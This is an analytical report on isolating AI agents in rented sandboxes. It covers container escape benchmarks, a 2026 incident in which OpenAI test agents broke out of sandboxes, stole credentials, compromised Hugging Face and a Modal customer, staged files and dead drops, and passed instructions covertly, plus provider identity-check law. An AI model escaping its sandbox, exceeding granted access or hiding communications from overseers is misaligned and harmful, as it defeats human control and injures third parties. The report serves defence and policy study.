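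Programs get files, memory and network connections from the kernel through system calls, of which Linux has several hundred. Ordinary containers on the same machine share the host's kernel. A bug in how the kernel handles one of these calls may let code in one container take over the kernel and, through it, every other container on the machine.

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. It runs as an ordinary program, which is why engineers call it a user-space kernel. It answers most system calls itself and makes only a restricted set of requests to the real kernel. An attacker therefore has to break gVisor and then find a further flaw that is reachable through those few requests. The drawback is that programs which make many system calls run more slowly, and some fail because gVisor does not imitate every feature of Linux.

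With a microVM, each tenant has its own Linux kernel, and an attacker who takes over that kernel controls only the microVM. The tenants still share a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. On Linux, the hypervisor usually consists of KVM, which is built into the host's kernel, and a separate program that imitates devices such as disks and network cards. QEMU, the long-established program for this, can imitate many devices, while Firecracker, which AWS built for microVMs, imitates only a handful and so has fewer places for a flaw.

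A customer with a dedicated machine does not share it with other customers, but still shares the provider's network and the systems that start and stop machines.

| Layer | What must fail before one tenant reaches another | Start-up and cost | Graphics processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The shared kernel, the container software or a single careless setting | Under a second; cheapest | Easy to add; tenants share the driver |
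| Container behind gVisor | gVisor, then the host's kernel | About as fast; some programs run slower | Works with many Nvidia processors, through the host's driver |
| MicroVM | The hypervisor or the processor's own separation | Usually under a second; some extra memory for each kernel | Depends on the software; Firecracker was built without it |
| Dedicated machine | The provider's network or management systems | Often minutes; the customer pays for idle time | Full support |

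The start-up times are approximate, and for a large test the time to load the disk image can matter more than the choice of layer. Graphics processors complicate the choice because they need a large driver. If gVisor passes requests to the host's driver, a tenant can again reach flaws in that driver. Most code-security tests can avoid this by not using a graphics processor.

### Which layers providers use

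Large providers mostly avoid running strangers' code in ordinary containers. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the biggest AI model providers typically use microVMs or gVisor, while many open-source agent tools rely on standard Docker containers because they are fast and compatible. Vercel uses microVMs, and Docker's own agent sandboxes have separate kernels. As of 2025, Modal ran its containers behind gVisor and E2B used Firecracker. According to a summary by AI Beat (2026), Anthropic uses gVisor for claude.ai, on isolated servers whose files disappear after each session.

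Customers can find it hard to compare these products. *Sandboxing and AI*, by the security engineer akingscote (2026), calls the market "an exhaustive and exhausting ecosystem". *The AI escape is a red herring* (Whiteley, 2026) argues that the real problem is that people can't tell a good sandbox from a bad one. "Sandbox" on a product page could refer to any layer in the table, so customers should look for the name of the isolation software and ask the vendor if the page doesn't give it.

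### Where isolation has failed

Kernel flaws are the most direct threat to ordinary containers, and those in KVM can also break virtual machine isolation. Linux developers usually fix a flaw quickly once they know about it, but the fix then has to reach the provider's machines. In an experiment described in Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), an agent used a kernel flaw that the developers had already fixed. The fix had not reached the researcher's version of Linux because nobody had classified the flaw as a security problem, so installing every security update would not have helped. Providers therefore need to run recent kernels as well as install updates promptly.

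The software that starts containers has also had flaws. In November 2025 the maintainers of runc, which starts containers for Docker and many other products, released a new version to fix three flaws that could let a malicious container interfere with the host. Unsafe settings are a more common cause of trouble, even when the software has no flaws. For example, a customer may give a container extra privileges or access to the program that controls all the other containers.

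Containers need additional software to use graphics processors. In July 2025 Nvidia fixed a flaw in its Container Toolkit that could let a malicious container image gain full control of the host. The flaw was particularly serious for providers that rent out the same graphics machine to several customers, and they had to update the toolkit on every such machine.

Side channels leak information through the processor. For example, one program's work can affect how long another program takes, which reveals something about that work. In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich showed that code in a virtual machine could read secrets from the host program running it, on several generations of AMD processors and some older Intel ones. Linux developers responded by changing the kernel to clear the relevant processor records when control passes from the virtual machine to the host program. Such protections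 slow the machine slightly, and owners sometimes turn them off. The Trail of Bits researcher had done so. The agent noticed and tried to read the host's memory through a side channel, but its method was too unreliable to use.

Finally, tenants share the services that manage their machines. Many providers use Kubernetes, which assigns containers to machines and holds credentials for doing so. At Hugging Face in July, an agent in control of one worker used credentials it found there to enter a container with extra privileges, and from there gained full control of the machine underneath. It used another credential to list about 54 destinations in the company's systems, according to OpenAI. Stronger isolation around each worker would have made it harder to take over the machine, but a management service would still have accepted a stolen credential. The fix for that is to give each worker fewer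 permissions and block its access to the management service.

### How well agents can break out

Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and AISI built SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark of container escape. It has 18 tasks, each with an unsafe setting or a publicly known flaw planted in it. Four tasks concern Kubernetes, eight the container software and its settings, and six the kernel. The agent starts inside the container and succeeds if it reads a secret file on the machine running the container. The researchers put the container inside a virtual machine so that an agent that escaped would still be confined.

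In the original results, GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%, though a later section of the paper gives 56% for Opus 4.5. Smaller models did much worse. No model solved any task in the two hardest groups. Still, many attempts cost only about a dollar, so an attacker could afford a lot of them.

Those results are out of date. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five attempts, though it could use 40 times as much text per run as the earlier models. In all 14 of its failed runs, the sandbox had stopped responding, typically because an attempted attack had crashed it. The benchmark counts a crash as a failure for the agent. On a shared machine, a crash of the host's kernel would also stop every other tenant's work, so even a failed escape attempt could harm them.

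The scores measure whether an agent can exploit a weakness known to be present, not how likely it is to escape a well-maintained container. The benchmark also excludes attacks on hypervisors. However, people do use the planted settings in hurried test environments. During development, models also found four ways out that the researchers had not planned, including default login details on the surrounding virtual machine. Similarly, in 2024 OpenAI's o1 model found a Docker control interface left open by mistake on a test machine and used it to read protected files.

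A related benchmark, UK Government BEIS's *SandboxBench*, has 15 challenges. Eight involve escaping a container, three getting data past a network filter, and four finding planted secrets. The benchmark therefore tests several parts of a sandbox that a customer has to set up correctly.

*Container Escape Benchmark* reports that Edera, which sells stronger isolation for containers, ran all 18 SandboxEscapeBench scenarios against its product and had no escapes when it was properly configured. The product blocked 16 outright. Of the other two, one involved a kernel attack that Edera describes as mitigated, and the other involved a storage setting that the operator had got wrong. This is a vendor's test of its own product, using scenarios designed for ordinary containers. It supports the case for adding a hypervisor, but provides little evidence of how well Edera's software would withstand an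 agent looking for new flaws in it.

In a Trail of Bits test, a researcher gave OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber a QEMU virtual machine on a Linux computer and told it to break out and read a file on the host. The researcher counts three escapes, although on the first attempt the host froze before the agent had read anything. That attempt used a kernel flaw disclosed a few weeks earlier. After a kernel update, the agent escaped through two flaws in the software that gives the virtual machine its network connection. The researcher then rebuilt QEMU and this networking software from the latest source code, and the agent escaped again after about 12 hours by combining four flaws, three of them previously unknown.

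The agent also found flaws it could not use. One was in QEMU's display code, which it could not reach because the researcher had started the machine without a display. Another let it write files on the host, but a separate security program blocked the locations it needed. Removing unused features and adding a second barrier both worked here. By contrast, one flaw used in the successful escape was in a QEMU feature needed only for Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, according to a QEMU maintainer quoted in a comment on *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026).

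The researcher then had the agent try to escape Firecracker. The agent froze the host through kernel flaws that Linux developers had already fixed, but it did not escape. The researcher thinks it might have with more time. Schneier says of using a virtual machine to contain an agent, "It won't work", but this experiment does not support so broad a claim. It ran on one researcher's computer, with an older version of Linux and processor protections turned off, and the agent did not escape the one purpose-built system. A provider that runs patched microVMs should do considerably better than the QEMU machine did, though one failed attack on Firecracker does not prove that it is safe.

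### OpenAI's move to microVMs

OpenAI's agents showed the same ability without anyone asking them to escape. On 9 July, two of them independently broke out of their sandbox, which was a container, and gained full control of the virtual machine around it, but they did not get out of the virtual machine.

Other agents got further on 19 July, when they noticed that the kernel beneath an Artifactory container had a recently published flaw, found an existing attack for it and adapted it to the machine. This gave them control of the worker node, one of the machines on which Kubernetes runs containers. They then gained administrator rights over the cluster and access to credentials for OpenAI's cloud accounts. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) points out that the flaw had been public for weeks and that OpenAI had rebuilt Artifactory earlier that month without patching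 the flaw.

The next day, OpenAI required every workload in its research sandboxes to use a microVM and began rebuilding the compromised cluster. Its August plan keeps the requirement for high-risk and untrusted model code.

The change deals well with what happened on 9 July, because an agent that breaks out of its container is still alone in a virtual machine with its own kernel. The change would have helped less on 19 July, because the agents started from a container belonging to a supporting service. A microVM around each sandbox does not protect an outside service that every sandbox can contact, so OpenAI's plan has separate measures to isolate, restrict or replace such services.

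### Has an agent crossed between tenants?

None of the incidents that OpenAI, Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI have described involved an agent breaking through a cloud provider's isolation to get from one customer's sandbox into another's. Modal says the July case did not affect any other customer's work. OpenAI's escapes on 9 and 19 July happened within its own research systems.

The closest incident to a crossing between customers happened at Hugging Face, which stores many users' data on shared systems. The July agents read some users' private datasets by exploiting flaws in its dataset processing and using stolen or forged credentials. The effect on those datasets' owners was the same as if isolation had failed, but a stronger isolation layer alone would not have prevented it.

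The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because a provider might not notice a successful crossing between customers, or might not disclose it. The experiments also show that agents can perform the individual steps, at least against ordinary containers and general-purpose virtual machines. For now, though, a customer with limited time should fix a public endpoint or unrestricted internet access before working on separation from other customers, because those are the weaknesses that have led to harm.

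### Green's argument about sandboxing

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote about the limits of sandboxing at the end of September. He is concerned about what agents can pass to each other while every sandbox remains intact. In his example, agents in separate sandboxes used OpenAI's shared package cache to leave instructions that changed what other agents did.

In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green calls the ingredients "the two halves of a worm", a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. One half is a message that takes over an agent, and the other is an agent willing to pass the message to more agents. Green then considers the same attack with people's personal assistants in place of the test runs, and email, Slack or shared documents in place of the package cache. These assistants have to read messages from outside to be useful, so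 no one can simply block these channels.

There is some evidence for each half. Messages from other agents drew many of OpenAI's agents into the July attack. Green cites work by OpenAI's alignment team which found that models will pass on instructions that copy themselves, although nobody has yet seen this outside research. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, mention OpenAI agents that found another channel, using an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions.

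One answer is that a sandbox with such a channel was badly built. A reader of Schneier's blog objected that nobody should use the word "sandbox" for something with network access. *Agent Safety is a Box*, by AWS engineer Brooker (2026), made the general case for containment in January, before these incidents. On this view, the shared cache was a flaw in the sandbox, and the remedy is to build a better one. This is mostly right for evaluations, since an evaluator can give each run its own copy of the packages.

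Containment works less well for an assistant that reads its owner's email. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, argues that containment controls whether an agent can reach a resource, while separate limits must control what it may do there. In its example, an agent was restricted to certain endpoints at a gym but not to its own user's reservations. Such limits would reduce the damage a hijacked assistant could do, but they would not stop it from passing on a message through a channel it is allowed to use.

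Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that training and safeguards have reduced the chance of a failure, but that the damage a failure could do grows as agents get more access. This is a good reason to keep strong isolation even if Green is right about its limits. An agent that obeys a malicious message can do much less damage from an empty microVM than from a machine it shares with others.

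Green's point also applies to rented sandboxes. If a provider lets several customers write to the same cache or image store, their agents could exchange instructions without breaking any isolation layer. A customer should therefore ask the provider about shared services as well as shared kernels.

### The university group's choice

The invented university group should rent microVMs. Its tasks need no graphics processors, and an extra kernel uses little memory compared with compiling a large program. The choice also follows NCSC advice, which Marchand and colleagues summarise. The NCSC treats a hypervisor as the bare minimum for strong isolation, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges.

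Each agent run and each outside team's submission should get its own microVM. If all the submissions ran in containers inside one large virtual machine, which would be cheaper, one team's code could attack another's through the shared kernel. The provider would see only one customer and have no reason to intervene. The student should also avoid shared folders that submissions can write to.

The ten-minute limit on submissions helps, since the agent in the Trail of Bits experiment needed hours, but the limit does not stop a team or its agent from preparing an attack elsewhere and submitting it ready to run. The group's own agents run for longer, so the student should set a time limit for them too.

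The student cannot inspect the provider's hypervisor, but can ask which isolation software it uses, how soon it installs kernel fixes, and whether it tells customers about attempted escapes. If the provider will not answer, the group should look for another one. Running the tests in an ordinary virtual machine on a department server would probably be worse, because the student would also have to keep the kernel and hypervisor up to date.

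A dedicated machine would not be shared with other customers, but it would cost far more for a test that runs occasionally. It would make sense if the group later added tasks that attack kernels or hypervisors, which are likely to crash the host even when everything goes as planned. The group should then keep that machine off the department's network and wipe it between test rounds.

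## What providers must know about the people who rent from them

An isolation layer works the same way no matter who rents the sandbox. A provider can also try to keep dangerous renters off its machines, or at least make sure it can identify them later. Laws that require this impose a know-your-customer duty, an idea that comes from banking.

### What the duty involves

A know-your-customer duty requires a business to collect each customer's name, address and similar details and check them against documents or independent records. If the customer is a company, the business must also check its beneficial owner, the person who really owns or controls it. The business must keep records of these checks for investigators and turn away customers it can't identify. Banks must also report suspicious transactions to the authorities.

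Most US identity rules for banks date from after the September 2001 attacks, and since 2018 banks have also had to identify the owners of their business customers. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes a November proposal from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, that would change how often banks collect this ownership information.

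*First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued*, a note by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, compares the US plan for cloud companies to these banking rules. The comparison has limits. A bank sees the amount, sender and recipient of every payment, so it can compare what customers do with who they claim to be. A provider that avoids looking at its customers' code and traffic may know little about them beyond who they are.

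### The US proposal for rented computing

On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed an executive order on foreign hackers' use of American computing infrastructure. According to BIS, the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, the order directs the department to propose know-your-customer requirements. The department's resulting proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), explains that hackers abroad had rented American servers for theft and espionage, then moved to new ones before investigators could catch up.

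The rule would apply to American companies that rent out "infrastructure as a service", meaning processing, storage or networking on which customers can run software they choose. It would cover free trials, dedicated machines and services that the provider partly manages, but not foreign subsidiaries of American providers. It would probably cover a company that rents out agent sandboxes, since customers pay to run their own code in them, though a provider might argue that its customers control too little of the system.

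Each provider would write its own identification programme. The provider would collect every customer's name, address, email address, phone number and means of payment, and the IP addresses they use to access the account. It would verify the identity of foreign customers, and of any foreign person who owns at least 25% of a customer or has substantial control over it. Providers could choose their own verification methods as long as these gave them a reasonable belief about who the person was.

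A provider that could not verify a customer's identity could refuse to open the account, or monitor the account more closely while it kept trying to verify them. It would have to keep its records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account, and report each year how often verification failed. It would also need a way to help legitimate customers who failed verification. Violations could lead to civil or criminal penalties.

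American customers would have to give the same information, but providers would not have to verify it. This is a serious gap, because a provider must decide who is foreign before it verifies anyone. A hacker abroad who signs up with a stolen American card and an American internet address might never be verified. The department seems to have noticed this problem, since it asked the public whether the required data would let providers tell foreign customers from American ones.

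Under the proposal, an American reseller, which buys computing from a provider and rents it to others, would have the same duties as a provider. It could adopt its supplier's identification programme instead of writing its own. A foreign reseller would need a programme that met the same standard, and its American supplier would have to give the department a copy within ten days of a request. If the supplier received evidence that the foreign reseller was not running such a programme, the supplier would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

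The definition of a provider is broad. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that it could include virtually any online service where users enter information. That seems exaggerated, since the definition only covers services that let users run software. But a public grader lets strangers run software on machines that its owner rents. If the invented university group were American, a lawyer could argue that it was a provider or reseller and had to identify its dozen outside teams. The department probably wasn't thinking of free academic graders, but its definition does include free services.

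None of these requirements is in force. As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal. The proposal has also lost part of its legal basis. The duties concerning foreign resellers, and a separate duty to report foreign customers who train certain large AI models, rested on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes as repealed. Identity checks by American providers rest on the 2021 order, so the department could still finalize that part.

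### Controls on remote access to chips

More recent US measures address a different concern, that Chinese companies can rent advanced AI chips in other countries that US law stops them from importing. BIS took the position in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

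The Remote Access Security Act would change this by letting BIS require licences for remote access to controlled technology and penalise violations. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) had announced a Senate version the month before. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think tank's brief, supports the idea but argues that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly. The bill was still moving through Congress on 30 July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

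BIS has tightened its rules on the chips themselves to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around its restrictions (BIS, 2026). The new rule took effect on 19 November, although BIS is accepting comments until January. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or their parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

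"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip power in US export rules. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, rates about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that were already providing this much to such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

In practice, the operator of such a data centre has to find out where its large customers and their parent companies are based, which is part of a know-your-customer duty. But the rule has little bearing on agent sandboxes, because it targets advanced chips and tests such as ExploitGym run on ordinary processors. A provider also cannot tell from the location of a customer's headquarters whether the customer has left an endpoint open.

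### China, the EU and the UK

China already imposes a broad duty of this kind. Its 2022 law against telecom and online fraud requires cloud providers, among others, to obtain each user's real identity and to refuse service to anyone who does not supply it.

The EU appears to have no general requirement that providers verify who rents computing from them. Its NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires companies that register internet domain names to verify who is registering them, but it mainly requires cloud companies to secure their own systems. Since August 2026, separate EU rules on electronic evidence have let judicial authorities in one member state order a provider in another to hand over customer data. These rules don't require the provider to verify its customers, so they help investigators only if it has collected accurate data.

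The UK also regulates the security of cloud services but seems to place no general duty on providers to check who rents them. European or British providers may still check customers' identities to prevent fraud or to comply with sanctions, which forbid business with certain people and organisations.

### What providers and developers ask today

Where the law does not require identity checks, providers decide what to ask. In comments on an early version of the US plan, companies told the Department of Commerce that they had no uniform practice but normally required an email address and a payment method. A payment card is weak evidence of identity because, although the issuing bank has checked the cardholder, the person entering the card number may have stolen it.

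Free credits can remove even this check. In 2025, E2B gave new customers $100 of computing without asking for a card. Such offers are useful to students and small research groups, but they may also be enough for an intruder who wants a base for a few days.

Providers also set acceptable-use rules, which commonly forbid attacks on other people's systems but usually allow customers to test the security of systems they control. As of 2025, AWS and Google Cloud let customers test many of their own resources without asking first. Such a permission would normally cover an agent that attacks a deliberately flawed program inside its own sandbox. An agent that tries to break out of the sandbox is attacking the provider's platform, so the evaluator should get written permission for that test. Telling the provider about any large hacking test in advance is sensible, because the provider may otherwise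 see attack tools in use and suspend the account halfway through.

Developers of models with strong hacking skills often check who their users are more carefully than the companies that rent out the machines check their customers. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber relies on identity verification. Since 2025 OpenAI has also asked some organisations to have someone show government ID before they can use certain advanced models through its API. The university group might pass a fairly thorough check to get a model with its cyber filters off, then rent the sandbox with a card and an email address. The developer would know who was using the model and the provider would know who was paying for the machine, but they would have no routine way to share that information.

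Developers' checks would not have helped in July, because OpenAI was testing its own models.

### Four renters

Identity checks are most useful against someone who rents under a false name. They force that person to obtain convincing documents or recruit someone else to open the account, which takes time and leaves evidence. They could also slow down an agent that tries to rent a machine on its own, since it has no identity documents. A document check would have been harder to pass than the sign-up that Mythos 5 completed on PyPI, but an agent that can steal credentials could look for someone else's verified account.

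In July, OpenAI's agents used other people's accounts, including one on a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. From 9 to 13 July, they used that account to store credentials, files for their attacks and replies from other services. Organization 1 could have known who owned the account without knowing that agents were using it. A verified phone number would have helped it warn the owner, but only after somebody had noticed the intrusion.

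A provider may never learn the name of a reseller's client. The US proposal would make resellers check their own clients, which is reasonable, but the provider would then depend on how well each reseller does this. The department could not estimate how many foreign resellers there were, because only the providers have that information. An outside testing firm could also rent machines for a developer that wants its unreleased model kept secret. If the firm runs the sandboxes itself, it might not count as a reseller, and the provider would then know only the firm's identity.

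Finally, an honest customer can give its real name and pay its bills but still leave an endpoint open to anyone. On the public record, this happened on Modal. Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026) reports that the agents compromised one of Modal's customers, citing Modal's technology chief and two other people. Nobody has named the customer, so its honesty is an inference, but neither Modal nor OpenAI has suggested that it gave false details, rented the machines for an attack or knew what the agents were doing.

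If Modal had checked this customer's passport at signup, the customer would presumably have passed and the endpoint would still have been open. The agents never applied to rent from Modal, so checking renters could not have kept them out. Accurate contact details might have helped Modal reach the customer sooner once it knew about the problem.

### Knowing the use or the users

A provider could also have a duty to know what customers are doing with its machines. When a customer makes an endpoint public, the provider might ask whether people outside the customer's organisation will be able to run code there. If so, it could require authentication or restrict outbound access. This is the best time to ask, because an answer given at sign-up may be wrong a month later.

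A customer's answer does little good unless the provider acts on it. The July customer might have truthfully described its application as a grader for CyberGym submissions and still deployed it without authentication. A customer who had put up a private copy and forgotten about it would probably have answered no, and a dishonest customer would also answer no. The provider therefore needs to check the authentication setting itself, or have the software refuse to publish the endpoint without a login.

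The 2024 US proposal leaves some room for this approach, because a provider could avoid the identity duty if the Commerce Secretary found that it followed good security practices against abuse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* describes work with the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group, on what such abuse-deterrence programmes might include. A programme that required authentication wherever strangers can run code would address the July weakness much more directly than a passport check.

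A duty to know the users would go further by requiring the customer to identify everyone who runs code on its sandbox. The university group could do this easily, as its student already issues keys to twelve known teams. It would be much harder for a benchmark with thousands of casual users, and might drive many of them away. In July, such a duty could have kept the agents out if the customer had obeyed it. However, if the agents got in with someone else's access key, they might still have passed as a known user.

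| Situation | Verify the renter | Ask about the use | Identify the users |
|---|---|---|---|
| False identity | Helps if the check exposes the false details | Little help; the renter can lie | Little help; the renter can invent users |
| Stolen account | Provides a contact to warn | Little help; the owner gave the answers | Little help; the intruder looks like the owner |
| Reseller's unnamed client | Identifies only the reseller | Helps if the reseller passes on the answers | Helps if the reseller checks its clients |
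| Honest customer with an open endpoint | Provides a contact to warn | Helps if the answer leads to authentication | Helps if the customer blocks unidentified visitors |

A provider can ask customers how they use its infrastructure without reading their code. It can also require a login on an endpoint without knowing what runs behind it, and offer private networking without inspecting the traffic. Ongoing monitoring is more intrusive, so a provider could reasonably accept a duty to ask about use but object to having to monitor it.

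### Whether identity checks are worth the cost

Opponents of identity checks worry about privacy. A provider that collects addresses, payment details and proof of identity becomes a more attractive target for thieves, and some security researchers have good reasons not to reveal who they are. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, adds that the US proposal could make foreign customers suspect government interference and lose trust in American providers.

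In its *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, the Commerce Department tried to limit what providers would hold. It left out national identity numbers, restricted access to employees who needed the information, and asked for a description of the evidence of identity in the provider's records. But some loss of privacy is unavoidable, because the records are meant to let investigators find out who rented a machine. The rule's purpose clause refers explicitly to law enforcement requests.

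Cost is another objection, especially for small providers and researchers. The department estimated that writing an identification programme would take 80 hours and cost $9,440, and that each new account would then cost about $39 to check. Its highest estimate assumed 1,000 such accounts a year per provider, which seems low for a large company where anyone can sign up online. At $39 each, 100,000 foreign sign-ups would cost $3.9 million to check, although automated checks should be much cheaper than the staff time in the estimate.

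A provider that has to spend even a few dollars on each trial account might stop offering free credits to foreign students. Delays and rejections could also cause a researcher with unusual documents to miss a deadline or give up. A sensible response is to match the check to the risk. An account that can run small programs with no internet access and no public endpoint needs little more than an email address. The provider could ask for proof of identity when the customer wants either internet access or a public endpoint. The 2024 proposal lets providers consider risk when they choose how to verify people, but it sets the same minimum data requirements for every account, including free trials.

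Some companies and groups that commented on the early US plan thought it would fail because skilled hackers would evade it by buying false documents, taking over existing accounts or renting from a provider in a country with looser rules. But someone who needs a new identity for every account can't replace a closed account as quickly, and if they use the same identity twice, investigators can connect the two accounts. The rule may therefore work better against careless or poorly funded attackers than against intelligence services.

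How much more is unclear. ITIF complained that the government had not presented clear evidence that the plan was needed or would work, and i2Coalition made a similar criticism. Their criticism is reasonable, and the July intrusion does not provide that evidence, because the agents used other people's accounts and an application open to the public.

Supporters can also argue that people behave better when others can identify them. This is plausible for someone who rents machines to attack a victim or sends an agent to do it. Fear of prosecution is unlikely to restrain the agent, and it would not have restrained OpenAI in July, because the company did not know what its agents were doing. A careless customer might do more to secure an endpoint if the provider could identify the customer to a victim, but probably only if the victim could then make the customer pay for the damage.

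## Noticing and stopping use of a sandbox as a staging point

An intruder who takes over an honest customer's sandbox never has to pass an identity check, so someone has to notice the misuse from what the sandbox does, and someone needs the authority to stop it. In July 2026, the victim noticed the attack and cut off the agents.

### What makes a sandbox useful to an intruder

Intruders seldom attack directly from their own computers, because the victim could trace or block them. A rented test environment is a convenient base because it already has the tools for building and running programs, and unfamiliar code attracts little attention there.

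The sandbox's traffic also comes from a reputable provider's network addresses. A victim can't easily block these addresses, since its own users may rent from the same provider. If the victim investigates, it will first find the provider and then a customer who may know nothing about the attack.

Human attackers have long used other people's machines for the same reasons. In the SolarWinds espionage campaign, discovered in December 2020, the hackers rented servers in their victims' own countries so that their connections looked local. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, took over hundreds of American home and office routers to hide where its attacks came from. The US Justice Department announced in January 2024 that the FBI had removed malware from them. In 2025 Google reported that another Chinese group, APT41, was distributing malware from free hosting services, including Cloudflare Workers,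 which runs small programs for customers. The Modal case appears to be the first on the public record to involve an AI test environment.

### The other staging points of July 2026

The agents also used a user's account at Organization 1, which stores software packages and container images, as a base. They began uploading files there on 9 July, 45 minutes after finding the user's leaked login. They used some of these files to attack OpenAI's own package mirror. One was the substitute for a trusted CyberGym image, and another was a package that let the agents run their own code on the mirror and steal the key it used to sign tokens. The mirror's requests to such a service would have looked routine. OpenAI found no sign of harm to Organization 1 beyond the use of the account.

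The agents passed instructions through public datasets on Hugging Face, so the victim was hosting part of the attack on itself. A script they had planted on the company's servers checked one dataset for new instructions every five seconds. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) describes two public repositories that the security firm's monitoring detected during the campaign. HiddenLayer catalogued 544 objects there, which the agents had uploaded over about eight and a half hours on 11 and 12 July. Anyone could open the repositories, and one file held a cloud credential that worked until shortly after midnight, so a second intruder could have used what the agents had stolen. HiddenLayer reported the credentials to the affected company but does not say when, so its discovery can't be counted as an early alarm.

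Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, reports that the agents also stored scripts using link shorteners, which turn long web addresses into short ones. The agents split the scripts across almost a million short links, from which the investigators reassembled more than 80,000 scripts and other payloads. Hugging Face knew that the agents had used link shorteners but did not know about these links, which had stayed online for more than two months.

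The agents had so many places to store things that they could have lost any one and carried on. A company that finds one staging point should look for others before assuming that the attack is over. The Modal container would have been harder to replace than a storage account, because it could run programs.

### Who noticed, and when

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
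| 27 June | OpenAI | An agent test scanning the research network | Let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI | Unauthorised accounts and software on the package mirror, after it had crashed | Rebuilt the mirror and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face | A pattern across alerts from its own systems | Cut off the agents, then disclosed the intrusion on 16 July |
| 19 July | OpenAI | Unusual requests involving the mirror's accounts | Began stopping the tests |
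| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | The same stolen credentials in both investigations | Connected the two cases |

On 27 June, before the attack on Hugging Face began, OpenAI's responders worked out that agents in an ExploitGym test were using the package mirror to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI now accepts that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

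Hugging Face says its alarm came from software that uses a language model to sort security alerts and look for connections between them. The alarm came late. The agents took the first secrets from the company's servers early on a Saturday, and their last recovered action was almost 58 hours later. According to noze's summary of the company's timeline, several security tools had reacted during the attack, but nobody had connected the alerts or raised their priority in time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

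OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

The next day OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files it had preserved from the Organization 1 account, and it asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion into its systems. Its investigation had also found the Organization 1 account and the network name of OpenAI's mirror. If OpenAI had deleted the stolen files, it might have taken longer to learn that its own agents were responsible.

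Neither Modal nor its customer is known to have raised an alarm before Modal's technology chief spoke to Axios on 28 July, although either may have noticed something earlier and kept it private.

### What the sandbox's logs made possible

Hugging Face's reconstruction depended on logs it retrieved from the Modal container. Its own records could show only what reached its systems, so it needed the container's logs to see the commands behind those requests and the preparation before them. The summary that Schneier quotes does not explain how Hugging Face got access to the logs or whether Modal or the customer agreed to it.

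After getting the logs, investigators still had to decode them, because the agents had split up and encrypted much of their data. A plain search found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after reproducing the agents' key. Hugging Face also tried using commercial AI models to help read more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours work that would normally take days. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises companies to test their investigation tools on real attack material before they need them.

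Short-lived sandboxes make this kind of reconstruction harder, because deleting one also deletes its files, command history and memory, which can hold encryption keys that exist nowhere else. The provider's network records may survive, but they show only that a sandbox contacted a server, not what it did there. Customers who use short-lived sandboxes should copy logs to another system during the run.

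Judging by the July dates, 90 days is a sensible minimum for keeping connection records, which take up little space. OpenAI recognised its own part 11 days after its agents took over the container, and the Swarm traces investigators told Hugging Face about the short links 74 days after the takeover. Records kept for one day would have been gone in both cases, and records kept for 30 days would have covered only the first. Evaluators should keep their test transcripts longer, since Anthropic did not find its January incident until August.

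Even a large set of logs has gaps. Wijk and colleagues report for METR (2026) that their datasets did not include some of the agents' communication and activity. Dubach notes of Hugging Face's findings that a lack of bulk copying in the logs investigators reviewed does not prove that no data got out.

### What a delay costs

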